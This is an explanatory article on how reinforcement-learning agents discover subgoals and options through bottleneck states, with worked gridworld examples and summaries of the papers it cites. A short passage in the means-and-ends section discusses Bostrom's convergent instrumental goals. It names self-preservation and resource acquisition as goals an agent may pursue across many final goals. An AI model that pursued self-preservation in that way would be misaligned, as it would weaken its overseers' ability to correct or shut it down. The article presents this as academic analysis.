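# Bottleneck States and Option Discovery: How Learning Agents Find Subgoals That Recur Across Tasks

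## What is a subgoal, and why would a learning agent look for its own?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program, or a dot in a simulated maze. Many tasks are long, and it helps to break them into steps, such as getting to a door and then dealing with what is behind it. A subgoal is an intermediate state or condition, such as being at the door. At first, programmers supplied subgoals by hand. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also built algorithms that let the agent pick subgoals from its own experience. Many of these algorithms look for bottlenecks, which are states that link otherwise poorly connected regions, so that many routes pass through them.

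### Two rooms and a doorway

An agent moves through two square rooms that sit side by side, each five cells by five, with a one-cell doorway in the middle of the wall between them. The cell where the agent stands is the *state*. The *actions* are the four moves (up, down, left, right), and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. After each action the environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. An action taken from the goal cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and every other action gives 0. The sequence of states in one attempt is a *trajectory*. The goal cell changes from task to task, but the walls stay the same. A set of tasks that share an environment but have different starts, goals or rewards is a *task family*.

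A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. To compare policies one needs a way to weigh reward now against reward later, and the usual way is *discounting*: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number γ between 0 and 1. The *value function* is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward to be had from each state,

$$V(s) = E\,[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\,].$$

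Suppose the goal is in the far corner of the east room, the goal cell is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. The doorway is seven steps away, so under the best policy it is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The opposite corner of the west room is fourteen steps away and is worth about 0.23. An agent with correct values can reach the goal without a map by always stepping to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

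Correct values are hard to learn. Most methods rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state under the best policy equals the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. In the simplest methods, value estimates therefore spread backwards from the goal one cell at a time, and only after the agent has reached the goal at least once. An untrained agent has to find the goal by moving at random. Only one of the 25 cells in the west room touches the doorway, and only one of the four moves from that cell goes through. A long random walk spends about equal time in every cell, so roughly one random step in a hundred enters the doorway, and half of those entries lead back into the room the agent came from.

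### Options

An agent that could decide "go to the doorway" in one go would escape most of this wandering. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave such decisions their standard form. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the package of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards described above; in a semi-MDP an action may take several steps.) They call a reusable multi-step behaviour an *option*, and it has three parts:

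- a start set *I*, the states in which the agent may begin the option;
- a policy π, which picks the moves while the option runs;
- a stopping rule β, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

Their everyday example is opening a door. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option can start only where there is a door, and it stops when the door is open. The west room's doorway option can start in any of the room's 25 cells. Its policy follows a shortest path to the doorway, and its probability of stopping is 0 inside the room and 1 at the doorway.

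A single move counts as an option that lasts one step, so an agent can choose between single moves and longer behaviours. If an untrained agent in the west room picks at random from the four moves and the doorway option, it picks the option about once in five choices and reaches the doorway within about eleven steps on average.

Options also speed up the spread of values. Suppose an agent starts option *o* in state *s*, collects discounted reward *r* over *k* steps, and stops in state *s′*. It can then adjust its estimate Q(*s*, *o*) of what that choice is worth:

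$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma^{k}\max_{o'}Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\,\big],$$

where α sets how far each adjustment goes. From the far corner of the west room *k* is 7, and one update connects the corner directly to the doorway. With single moves the same information has to pass through every cell between them.

The only benefit of options is faster learning or planning. They don't improve the best performance an agent can achieve because, as Sutton and colleagues point out, the best policy over single moves is already as good as any policy that uses options.

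### How a subgoal becomes an option

The agent can learn a policy for the doorway option by treating "reach the doorway" as a small reinforcement learning problem with its own reward, called a *pseudo-reward*. Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, defines the term narrowly, as a number attached to each way a subtask can end, typically 0 for ending at the subgoal and a negative number for ending anywhere else. Later usage is looser. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) use the term for any reward signal that belongs to an option and is separate from the environment's reward.

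The simplest pseudo-reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the doorway. Without discounting, the value of a cell is then minus its distance from the doorway, so it is −1 beside the doorway and −7 in the far corner. A policy that maximises the total reward takes the fewest steps, and that policy becomes the option's π. After training, the agent no longer needs the pseudo-reward and decides whether to use the option based on the current task's reward.

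Other reward designs lead to much the same routes. Sutton and colleagues gave +1 for reaching the target hallway and 0 for leaving the room any other way, and relied on discounting to favor faster routes. *Local Graph Partitioning as a Basis for Generating Temporally-Extended Actions* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2004) combined a large bonus for reaching the subgoal with a small penalty for each move and a large penalty for leaving the start set.

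An agent can do this training before it has a task. In one experiment by Sutton and colleagues, the agent moved at random through a grid of four rooms, with no goal and no reward from the environment. It learned values for eight hallway options at once, and these reliably approached the correct values. Sutton and colleagues gave the agent the hallways as subgoals and left open where subgoals should come from.

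### When a subgoal pays for itself

The same four rooms show how much a good set of options can speed up planning. Sutton and colleagues gave a planner two options per room, one for each hallway leading out, and had it compute values by repeated sweeps over the whole grid. Each single move went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. With single moves alone, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep. With the hallway options and a hallway as the goal, every state had an accurate value after two sweeps.

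That case favored options, as the paper acknowledges, because the goal was also a subgoal. A second experiment put the goal in the middle of a room. Hallway options alone could no longer solve the task, since they stop only at hallways. With both options and single moves, the planner had nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth sweep. With single moves alone, it would by then have reached only the cells within three steps of the goal. When the agent learned by acting instead of planning, options again got it to both goals much sooner, even on the first attempt. For the mid-room goal, though, an agent restricted to hallway options did worse than the others in the long run.

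In these experiments, the researchers had chosen the hallways, written the options and, for the planning runs, supplied exact predictions of where each option would end. The results therefore leave out the experience and computation an agent would need to do all of that when finding its own subgoals. Klissarov and colleagues call it a common pitfall that discovering the structure of a problem can take more resources than solving the problem directly with single moves. An agent that will face only one task may well be better off without subgoals.

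Finding a subgoal is more worthwhile when the agent can reuse it. Dietterich gives an example within a single task, in which a simulated taxi must fetch a passenger and then deliver them. Both halves involve driving to a named location, so an agent that learns to drive there once can use the skill twice. Across a family of tasks, reuse happens on a larger scale. The agent finds the doorway once and recovers some of that effort each time a later task takes it through.

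How soon it breaks even depends on how often that happens. Let finding the doorway and training the option cost *C* steps of experience. Let a fraction *p* of later tasks need the doorway, each of them saving *s* steps of learning, and let every other task lose *c* steps because the agent has one more choice to try and reject. The agent comes out ahead after *N* tasks if

$$N\,[\,p\,s - (1-p)\,c\,] > C.$$

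In an invented example, *C* = 6,000, *s* = 500 and *c* = 100, and starts and goals are scattered evenly, so about half the tasks cross between rooms. The option then saves an average of 200 steps per task, and the total saving reaches *C* after 30 tasks. If only one task in ten crosses between the same rooms, the option adds an average of 40 steps per task, so the total saving never reaches *C*.

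### What the discovery methods count

Klissarov and colleagues reduce most methods for finding bottlenecks to one template: search the agent's experience for bottleneck states, assign a pseudo-reward for reaching each one, train an option to reach it, and add that option to those the agent can choose from. A bottleneck can be a condition as well as a place. In a video game where a key unlocks the next level, an algorithm can treat having the key just like reaching a doorway, because both give the agent access to new territory.

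Methods for recognising bottlenecks differ in what they measure. In *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, McGovern and Barto (2001) give high scores to states found on many successful trajectories and few failed ones. Betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other pairs of states that pass through a given state. Graph-cutting methods, including the one by Şimşek and colleagues, look for a place where few transitions link two regions that are densely connected within themselves.

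In the two rooms, all three counts point to the doorway, but they measure different things. A count of successes depends on which tasks the agent attempted. Counts of shortest paths and connections depend on the layout, or as much of it as the agent has seen, and stay the same wherever the goal is. Şimşek and colleagues argue that because their subgoals do not depend on reward, they help with many tasks in the same environment. Getting to the doorway, for example, is useful whatever the agent has to do in the other room.

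The argument is sound, but it applies only when the goal is in the other room. If the goal is in the room where the agent already is, the doorway is still a bottleneck, but the agent has no reason to go there. Because the subgoal doesn't depend on reward, it stays the same when the goal moves. That doesn't determine how many tasks require it, and the break-even calculation depends on that number.

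### Means and ends

An agent pursues a *means* because it leads to something else, and an *end* for its own sake. In the two-room task, the goal is the end and the doorway is a means. The doorway's value of 0.48 is the goal's value of 1 discounted over seven steps. If the reward at the goal is removed, the doorway's value falls to 0 once the agent relearns its values. But a high value doesn't show that a state is a means. If the goal is moved to the west-room cell next to the doorway, the doorway's value rises to 0.9, although an agent that starts in the west room gains nothing by going through it.

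Philosophers of artificial intelligence apply a related idea much more broadly. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines convergent instrumental values as those whose attainment would make an agent more likely to realise its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The proposed examples include self-preservation, better technology and more resources. An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would still have reason to stay in existence, since it could then calculate more digits. These values are also called *convergent instrumental means*, which avoids confusion with the value function.

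A doorway resembles a convergent instrumental goal such as self-preservation in that both are useful for many different goals. But Bostrom's definition covers almost any final goal and a range of situations, whereas a task family keeps to one environment and often varies only the position of the goal. A doorway that serves half the tasks in one pair of rooms may be only loosely related to self-preservation, or it may be a small, measurable example of the same thing. A measure called POWER, which averages how well an agent could do from a state over many possible reward functions, offers one exact way to compare discovered subgoals with convergent instrumental goals.

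An agent could also come to value a subgoal as an end in itself. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns more, but to have reason to protect its final goals from change. On that view, the agent should stop heading for the doorway once it no longer leads to a goal. In option discovery, however, reaching the doorway was the end while the agent was learning to get there. The pseudo-reward didn't depend on any goal beyond the doorway, and the option's own values are highest right at the threshold. The agent therefore keeps these values alongside another set in which the doorway matters only as a route to what lies past it. A direct test would be to move every goal into the west room permanently, start the agent there, and see whether it still heads for the doorway.

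## How can an agent find subgoals by comparing attempts that succeeded?

After an agent has reached its goal several times, it can compare the routes it took. If they all pass through one state but otherwise differ, that state may be worth learning to reach directly. The earliest discovery methods work from recorded trajectories and, in some versions, labels for which ones succeeded, without needing a map of the environment.

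### Counting visits

The simplest approach is to count how often the agent visits each state. *Emergent Hierarchical Control Structures* (Digney, 1996) introduced Nested Q-learning, which builds its own hierarchy of behaviours. The hierarchy splits one large value function into many small ones, which the agent can recombine without losing what it has learned. *Learning Hierarchical Control Structure for Multiple Tasks and Changing Environments* (Digney, 1998) improved the algorithm and compared hierarchical with non-hierarchical learning on a simulated robot given a series of related tasks. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals* (McGovern and Barto, 2001) describes the subgoals in Digney's system as states that the agent visits often or where the reward changes sharply.

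The result depends on whether the agent counts every visit to a state or only the first visit in each attempt. Suppose it makes ten successful attempts in the two rooms and crosses the doorway once in each. In two of them, it also gets stuck in a far corner, for fifteen steps each time. The corner gets 30 counts if every visit is included but only 2 if just first visits are, while the doorway gets 10 either way. Agents spend much more time inside rooms than in doorways, so counting every visit mostly shows where the agent lingered.

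McGovern and Barto mapped both counts for an agent in a 21-by-10 grid with two rooms and a doorway. The agent used Q-learning, the single-move version of the update rule for options, and had made about thirty attempts. The map of every visit was little help in finding the doorway. The doorway was easier to see on the map of first visits.

Even first visits are informative only when the agent's routes are fairly direct. A beginner may pass through nearly every cell of both rooms before it reaches the goal, so nearly every cell gets one count. McGovern and Barto also objected that visit counts are noisy, that it isn't obvious how to use them in continuous or very large state spaces, and that they offer no principled way to learn from failed attempts.

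### Diverse density

McGovern and Barto instead adopted a score from a method that other researchers had applied to drug discovery. In *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*, Maron and Lozano-Perez consider a molecule that can bend into many shapes. If it binds to a target protein, at least one of its shapes fits, but the chemist can't tell which. If it doesn't bind, none of them fits. They treat each molecule as a *bag* of shapes, positive if the molecule binds and negative if it doesn't, and look for a shape common to the positive bags and absent from the negative ones.

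*Diverse density* is high at a point when many different positive bags come near it and the negative bags stay far away. Simply counting nearby shapes would let one bag with many similar shapes outweigh several bags that agree. Maron and Lozano-Perez tested diverse density on five positive and five negative bags, each holding 50 random points in a large square. A bag was positive if any of its points fell in a small square in the middle. Ordinary density had no clear peak. Diverse density was highest inside the small square, although chance clusters elsewhere produced other large peaks. Maron and Lozano-Perez acknowledge that one of those peaks could have been the highest with a little more bad luck, though the risk shrinks as the number of bags grows.

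McGovern and Barto treat each trajectory as a bag and the states along it as the bag's contents. Successful trajectories are positive and failed ones negative. The researcher decides what success means, for instance reaching the goal at all, or reaching it within a set number of steps. With *n* successes and *m* failures, the diverse density of a candidate state *t* is

$$DD(t)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t\mid B_i^{+})\;\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(t\mid B_i^{-}),$$

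where

$$P(t\mid B_i^{+})=1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-p_{ij}^{+}\bigr),\qquad P(t\mid B_i^{-})=\prod_{j}\bigl(1-p_{ij}^{-}\bigr).$$

Here *p* measures how well the *j*-th state of trajectory *i* matches *t*. Maron and Lozano-Perez use exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the two states. The factor for a success is a *noisy-or*, the probability that at least one state on the trajectory matches *t*, and the factor for a failure is the probability that none does.

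If a successful trajectory passes through *t*, it contains a state at distance 0, for which *p* is 1. The trajectory then contributes a factor of 1, however many times the agent visited *t*. A trajectory that only comes near *t* contributes a factor between 0 and 1, because a state one cell away has a *p* of about 0.37.

Suppose a state gets 0.9 for each successful trajectory that visits it and 0.1 for each one that misses it, and its score is the product of these values. After four successes, a doorway on all four trajectories scores 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. A room cell on two of them scores 0.9² × 0.1², or 0.0081. The doorway's score is 81 times as high, although it is on only twice as many trajectories.

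If the agent then passes through the doorway, misses the room cell and fails to reach the goal, the doorway's score is multiplied by 0.1 and falls to 0.0656. The room cell's score is multiplied by 0.9 and falls to 0.0073, so the doorway's score drops from 81 times the room cell's to 9 times. A second failure of the same kind makes the two scores equal. The original formula penalizes failure more heavily. The doorway has a *p* of 1 on the failed trajectory, so the factor 1 − *p* is 0 and the product stays at 0 no matter how many later attempts succeed.

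In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues replace the noisy-or with a simpler formula, the number of visits to a state divided by the length of the trajectory. This is easy to compute, but it has the same problem as counting every visit. In a successful trajectory of forty steps, a doorway that the agent crosses once gets 1/40, while a corner where it spends fifteen steps gets 15/40.

Maron and Lozano-Perez derive the product of factors from Bayes' rule by assuming that every point is equally likely beforehand to be the target and that the bags are independent once the target is fixed. Learning agents tend to violate the second assumption because they often repeat routes that worked. Ten successes along the same route are weaker evidence than ten along different routes, but the formula gives them the same weight.

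### From a high score to an option

McGovern and Barto's agent looks for subgoals while it is still learning the task. After each attempt it goes through the following steps:

1. It saves the trajectory and adds a positive or negative bag to its collection.
2. It computes diverse density and picks out the peak states.
3. For each peak state it updates a running average, which starts at 0, by the rule c ← λ(c + 1), where λ is a number between 0 and 1.
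4. If a state's average exceeds a threshold and the state passes a filter, the agent creates an option to reach it.

The running average guards against accidental peaks early on, when there are only a few bags. If λ is 0.9, the average for a state that is a peak every time is 0.9, then 1.71, then 2.44 and so on, approaching λ/(1 − λ), which is 9. With a threshold of 5, the state would qualify after eight peaks. As McGovern and Barto write the rule, the average changes only when the state is a peak. Eight scattered peaks therefore count as much as eight in a row, although their stated aim was to find bottlenecks that appear early and persist.

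McGovern and Barto filter out states near the start and the goal. Every successful trajectory ends at the goal, so without the filter, the goal and the cells around it would score as high as any doorway, as would the area around a fixed start. The researcher has to set the size of the excluded area for each task, and the filter would also remove a doorway beside the goal.

The option's start set contains every state the agent visited in the *n* steps before it reached the subgoal in any saved trajectory, where *n* is a parameter. The option stops at the subgoal or when the agent leaves the start set. Its pseudo-reward is −1 per step and 0 on stopping, with an optional penalty for leaving the start set. The agent learns the option's policy by *experience replay*, repeating learning updates on stored moves, so the policy is already usable when the agent first tries the option.

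### Does it help?

The main experiment used the 21-by-10 grid. The agent started at a random place in the left room, and the goal was in the lower right corner of the other room. Each move went in the chosen direction nine times out of ten and in a random direction otherwise. Over 30 runs, with one option allowed per run, the agent most often chose subgoals in or near the doorway. After adding its option at about the twentieth attempt, it reached the goal in far fewer steps than an agent with only single moves. The gap between the average learning curves was larger than one standard deviation.

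The agent always kept going until it reached the goal, so there were no failed attempts to use as negative bags. The experiment shows that an agent can find a doorway by looking for states common to many successful attempts, but it doesn't test the part of the formula that uses failures.

Training the option also involves extra learning updates, which alone might have produced the improvement. McGovern and Barto tested this with two controls. One agent created no option and made about the same number of replay updates on states from all over the grid. It learned faster than the agent without replay but slower than the agent with options. Another agent replayed only the states that would have made up the option's start set and used them to update its main value function. It did almost exactly as well as the agent with options. So on the first task, most of the benefit came from having a good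 policy for reaching the doorway, and storing that policy as an option made little difference. The second control still depended on discovery, because the doorway determined which states the agent replayed.

The option made much more difference when the task changed. McGovern and Barto moved the goal to the upper right corner and made moves less reliable, so that they succeeded 80% of the time. An agent that kept its old options learned the new task considerably faster than an agent with only single moves. They then tested agents that carried over state values instead of options. One started with all the values learned on the old task, and another with only the values from the option's start set. Both did drastically worse. The plot for this comparison goes up to 18,000 steps per attempt, while the plot of the options agent and the single-move agent goes up to 3,000.

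The old values probably led the agent towards the old goal. An agent that follows them goes to the lower right corner, finds no reward, and has to lower its estimates a little at a time until another location has a higher one. Values from the start set alone would cause a similar problem by keeping the agent near the doorway until they fade. The option's own values measure the distance to the doorway, so they stay correct when the goal moves. In this task family, the pseudo-reward could therefore keep what the agent had learned about reaching the doorway separate from what it had learned about one particular goal, which the task's reward could not do.

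McGovern and Barto also tried the method on a simulated robot with a gripper, sonar and a simple camera. The robot had to find a ball, pick it up and put it down near a wall without touching the wall. They limited the search for subgoals to two measurements, the width of the ball in the camera image and its distance from the centre. Over 30 runs, the robot consistently found the subgoal of being close to the ball and facing it, which it needs to do before it can grip the ball. This suggests the method could work outside grids, although the researchers had already narrowed the search to the two measurements that mattered. They did not report whether the subgoals helped the robot learn.

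### The trouble with failed attempts

Kretchmar, Feil and Bansal, in *Improved Automatic Discovery of Subgoals for Options in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the algorithm to a larger two-room problem and found it unreliable. Most failures occurred because good candidates appeared on failed trajectories. An agent can easily get through the doorway and then run out of time before it finds the goal. A single attempt like this rules out the doorway, and it becomes more likely to occur as the agent makes more attempts, so more experience makes the result worse. McGovern and Barto had recognised the problem, and suggested weakening the influence of each negative example or giving trajectories degrees of success.

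Kretchmar and colleagues had to set several parameters precisely before any useful subgoal appeared, including the number of trajectories, their length and when to start recording. They also objected to measuring distance in space, because two cells on opposite sides of a wall are close on the floor plan but may be many steps apart. They point out that even in the two-room task, the states around the goal scored highest, followed by those near the start and then the doorway. The method needed the hand-made filter to identify the doorway.

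Their alternative uses only successful trajectories and scores each state by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of these trajectories that contain the state, after removing any loops. The second depends on the state's distance in steps from the start or the goal, whichever is nearer. They divide this distance by the trajectory's length and double it, so that it is 0 at either end and 1 at the midpoint. They then take the lowest value from any trajectory that contains the state and pass it through a bell-shaped curve. In a two-room test, they ignored roughly the first 150 trajectories, which were long and inefficient, and used the next 50. One of the two doorway cells scored highest.

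This removes the filter but assumes that good subgoals lie near the middle of a route. If a twenty-step route begins three steps from the doorway, the doorway's distance figure is only 0.3 before the curve is applied, however many successes pass through it. Kretchmar and colleagues also discarded failures, so neither of these two-room tests provides evidence that comparing successes with failures is better than counting successes alone.

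### Counting over many tasks

The goal scores highly in these experiments because it is always in the same place. Stolle and Precup (2002) assumed that the agent would face many goals in an environment that otherwise stays the same. Their agent counts how often it visits each state across all these tasks, and a greedy procedure picks subgoals with high counts. Bacon (2013), in *On the Bottleneck Concept for Options Discovery*, notes that this removes the need to label trajectories as good or bad. To form the start set, the agent takes states that appear more often than average on paths to the subgoal and adds the states between them. Klissarov and colleagues describe the approach as diverse density defined over a task family.

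If starts and goals are spread evenly over the two rooms, about half of all routes cross from one room to the other. All of those routes pass through the doorway, while no single goal cell is on more than a small fraction of routes, so the agent doesn't need a filter to remove the goal. The two cells next to the doorway, one on each side, get slightly more visits than the doorway itself, because they are on all the same routes and also on a few that stay inside one room. This hardly matters in practice, since an option that stops one step from the doorway saves nearly as much wandering.

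Stolle and Precup tested their algorithm in two grids. One had bottlenecks, and the algorithm found them. The other was empty and had no obvious subgoals, but the algorithm still found options that helped the agent explore more quickly.

A single row of five cells helps explain the result in the empty grid. The row has ten pairs of cells. The middle cell lies between the two ends of four pairs, its neighbours lie between three each, and the end cells lie between none. The middle cell therefore gets the most traffic, although it is no narrower than the others. A high count over many tasks shows that a state lies on many routes, but not that it is a bottleneck, and the empty grid suggests that a subgoal can be useful without being one. With enough tasks and direct enough routes, the count approaches betweenness. Şimşek and Barto (2007), in *Betweenness Centrality as a Basis for Forming Skills*,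 choose subgoals by a closely related score, which covers only the shortest paths that begin at one given state.

### Looking for shared behaviour instead of shared states

Solutions to different tasks can also share behaviour. On every task that starts in the west room and ends in the east room, the agent should take the same route to the doorway. An algorithm can look for this shared part of the policy without scoring states as possible subgoals.

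Thrun and Schwartz, in *Finding Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, did this before McGovern and Barto, with an algorithm called SKILLS. A skill in their sense is a policy that covers only some of the states and that several tasks can share. Sharing makes the agent's policies shorter to write down, but it may force some tasks to accept a move that isn't the best for them. The algorithm minimises

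$$E = \text{performance loss} + \eta \times \text{description length},$$

where η sets how much brevity is worth. Suppose four tasks all cross from the west room to the east. Storing one move per cell for each task takes 4 × 25 = 100 entries for the west room. One shared skill takes 25. With η at 1.2, the value Thrun and Schwartz used in their first experiment, the 75 entries saved are worth 90 units of performance. If the tasks all need to go to the doorway anyway, sharing costs nothing.

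The algorithm's test used a grid with three rooms in a row. Each of four tasks started in one corner and ended in the opposite one, and the agent could learn two skills. After 30,000 training steps per task, one skill led to the left door and the other to the right door, and each served two tasks. The skills stopped at the doors because beyond them the best moves for the two tasks sharing a skill pointed in opposite directions, so a shared policy would have performed too poorly.

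The skills an agent finds this way don't always lead through bottlenecks. When Thrun and Schwartz allowed six skills, two still led through the middle room between the doors, but the other four moved the agent out of corners, which aren't bottlenecks in any ordinary sense. The agent could use each corner skill in three tasks, but a skill for crossing the middle room in only two. In a more complicated grid, with 20 tasks and 25 skills, training typically took about ten times as long and the skills were less stable.

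*PolicyBlocks* (Pickett and Barto, 2002) also starts from finished solutions. The agent finds the parts that solutions to earlier tasks have in common, turns them into reusable multi-step actions, and uses these to learn later related tasks faster.

### The agent has to succeed first

All of these methods need an agent that can already solve tasks, or is close to doing so. McGovern and Barto acknowledge that their agent must first reach the goal using single moves or options it already has. By the time it has succeeded often enough to recognise the doorway, it has done much of the exploring that an option was meant to save. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that in such cases better exploration is clearly not the main benefit. Instead, the agent learns faster from the rewards it has already found and gains skills it can reuse.

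When all the successes come from one task, the agent can find only subgoals that lie on its routes for that task. For example, in a square of four rooms with a doorway between each pair of neighbours, an agent might start in the north-west room and have its goal in the south-east. If it settles on the route through the north-east room, its successful trajectories may never include the two doorways of the south-west room, although these would be just as useful to an agent with a different goal.

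Using many goals solves this problem, but the agent has to solve many tasks. Thrun and Schwartz found that discovering useful skills could take up to ten times as long as finding nearly optimal policies for the tasks. There is also little theory for judging which of these methods is best. Bacon argues that methods based on visit counts need little computation and can run while the agent learns, but rely so heavily on heuristics that they are hard even to compare.

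Collecting successful attempts takes extra steps only if the agent wouldn't have solved the tasks anyway. Suppose it solves 20 practice tasks of 500 steps each, purely to find subgoals. That adds 10,000 steps to discovery. If an option saves an average of 200 steps per later task, as in the earlier break-even example, the agent needs 50 more tasks to make up for those steps.

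## How can subgoals be read from the layout of the environment?

An agent can learn which states are adjacent without solving any task. In a few thousand random moves through the two rooms, it will make nearly every move the walls allow. Several discovery methods turn a record of such moves into a *transition graph*, which has a node for each state and an edge from *s* to *s′* if at least one action has some chance of taking the agent from *s* to *s′*. Edges have a direction because some moves are irreversible. Once a taxi has picked up its passenger, it can't go back to a state in which the passenger is still waiting.

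### Finding the cheapest cut

*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) treats travel from a start state to a goal state as flow through a network of pipes. Each edge has a capacity, the most flow it can carry. A *cut* is a set of edges whose removal leaves no route from start to goal, and its capacity is the sum of theirs. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut, the one with the smallest capacity, so this cut lies where the network is narrowest. Standard algorithms find it without trying every way of dividing the graph.

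Which bottlenecks are found depends on the capacities assigned to the edges. Using the number of times the agent has made each move would give too much capacity to edges near the start, where an untrained agent spends most of its time. Giving every edge the same capacity would ignore how likely each move is. Menache and colleagues compromised by dividing the number of moves from *i* to *j* by the number of visits to *i*, which identified bottlenecks best in their experiments.

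In the two five-by-five rooms, an agent moving at random from the cell beside the doorway goes through the doorway one time in four, so that edge has a capacity of 0.25. Cutting it separates the rooms. Cutting off a corner cell requires cutting two edges with a total capacity of 0.5, and cutting straight down the middle of a room requires cutting five, with a total capacity of 1.25.

A cheap cut may still be useless if it separates only a handful of states from the rest. The algorithm therefore also computes a quality score,

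$$\frac{|N_s|\,|N_t|}{A(N_s,N_t)},$$

where |*N*ₛ| and |*N*ₜ| are the numbers of states on the start side and the goal side, and *A* is the number of edges between them. If *A* counts edges in one direction, the doorway cut scores 25 × 26 / 1 = 650, and a cut around one corner scores 1 × 50 / 2 = 25. When a cut scores above a threshold, the states just across it become subgoals. The agent trains an option to reach each of them from anywhere on the start side, by experience replay with a positive pseudo-reward at the subgoal.

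Menache and colleagues tested Q-Cut under the same conditions as McGovern and Barto's two-room experiment. The agent improved noticeably within two or three attempts, whereas diverse density had needed about 25. The agent adds the doorway's edges to its map after a single crossing. In a second maze with two passages between the rooms, the cut includes both passages even if the agent has nearly always used one of them. However, the researchers helped Q-Cut by choosing a start state in one room and the goal in the other as the two ends of the flow, which guaranteed that the bottleneck lay between them.

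With more rooms, a single cut of the whole graph is less likely to find every doorway. A version called Segmented Q-Cut divides the graph at each bottleneck it finds and searches the pieces separately. In a six-room maze, it found its first bottleneck on average halfway through the first attempt and two more during the second, before the agent had learned where the goal was.

### Cutting only what the agent has just seen

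Cutting the whole graph doesn't always single out the useful states. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, give the example of a grid with a one-step shortcut added between two distant cells. The two ends of the shortcut are useful because they offer the only one-step passage between their surroundings. But the best cut of the full graph has 20 other states along its border, and it doesn't distinguish the two ends from them.

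Their algorithm, L-Cut, works on a small graph drawn from the agent's latest moves, up to 500 of them in the experiments. If the agent wanders around one part of the grid, takes the shortcut and wanders around another part, the small graph consists of two clumps with a single link. L-Cut divides it into blocks *A* and *B* so as to make the *normalised cut* small:

$$NCut(A,B)=\frac{cut(A,B)}{vol(A)}+\frac{cut(B,A)}{vol(B)}.$$

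Here *cut*(*A*, *B*) is the number of recorded moves from *A* to *B*, and *vol*(*A*) is the number of moves that start in *A*. The first term therefore estimates the chance that an agent in *A* will be in *B* one step later. Suppose 250 moves start in each room, and the agent crosses three times one way and twice the other. The score is 3/250 + 2/250 = 0.02, which is below the limit of 0.05 that Şimşek and colleagues used. A cut around a single corner cell has a much higher score, because a wandering agent leaves a corner on at least half of its moves. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so L-Cut approximates it using an eigenvector of a matrix built from the graph, a technique that spectral methods develop much further.

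A small sample can mislead because even in an empty room, a random path sometimes leaves two clumps of states with a thin link between them. L-Cut therefore makes a state a subgoal only after it has appeared in more than 10 small graphs and bordered a good cut in more than a quarter of them. In a two-room grid, L-Cut chose exactly one subgoal in each of 50 runs, picking the doorway in 34 runs and a cell next to it in the other 16. In a taxi task with 500 states, it found about 12 subgoals per run, and 93% of them involved reaching the passenger or picking the passenger up. In both tasks, the agent learned faster than one with only single moves. For L-Cut to work well in the two-room grid, however, Şimşek and colleagues had to give the agent a tiny penalty for every move, since otherwise it had no reason early on to prefer a short action to a long one.

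### Counting the routes through a state

A cut locates a weak link between two regions. Şimşek and Barto, in *Skill characterization based on betweenness* (2008), argue that a weak link is only a symptom, and that a doorway is useful because it lies between many starting points and many destinations. They measure this directly with a weighted form of betweenness:

$$b(v)=\sum_{s\neq t\neq v}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\,w_{st}.$$

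- *v* is the candidate subgoal.
- *s* and *t* are a start and a destination, and the sum covers all pairs of states other than *v*.
- σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t*.
- σₛₜ(*v*) is the number of those paths that pass through *v*.
- *w*ₛₜ is the weight, or importance, of travelling from *s* to *t*.

If a pair of states has three shortest paths between them and one passes through *v*, the pair contributes a third of its weight. When moves carry different penalties, the shortest path is the one with the smallest total penalty.

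In a simple example, two rooms have four states each, and every state in a room is one step from every other state in that room. A doorway state connects one state in the first room to one in the second. The eight states other than the doorway form 28 pairs, and the doorway lies on the shortest route for the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs whose states are in different rooms. The first-room state next to the doorway lies on the shortest route for 15 of the 28 pairs formed by the other states, because routes from the other three states in its room to the doorway or the four states beyond must pass through it (3 × 5 = 15). The remaining states in the room lie on no shortest routes between other states, because all the states in their room are one step apart.

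Şimşek and Barto choose *local maxima* as subgoals, meaning states whose betweenness is higher than that of every state one step away. Here, only the doorway qualifies. A threshold of one half would also select both of its neighbours, giving the agent three options that do almost the same thing.

In a real grid, a cell beside the doorway can rank above the doorway itself, as it does with visit counts over many tasks. With two rooms of 25 cells, the doorway lies between 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of cells. The cell beside it lies between 24 × 26 = 624 pairs on routes that reach or cross the doorway, and between four more pairs along the wall, with one cell directly above it and one directly below. In Şimşek and Barto's two-room grid, too, the local maxima were the two cells on either side of the doorway.

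### Weighting routes by the tasks to come

With equal weights, betweenness doesn't reflect how many tasks require passing through the doorway, but the weights *w*ₛₜ can correct this. Şimşek and Barto propose setting them based on the reward function, or on a probability distribution over possible reward functions when the agent doesn't know which one it will face.

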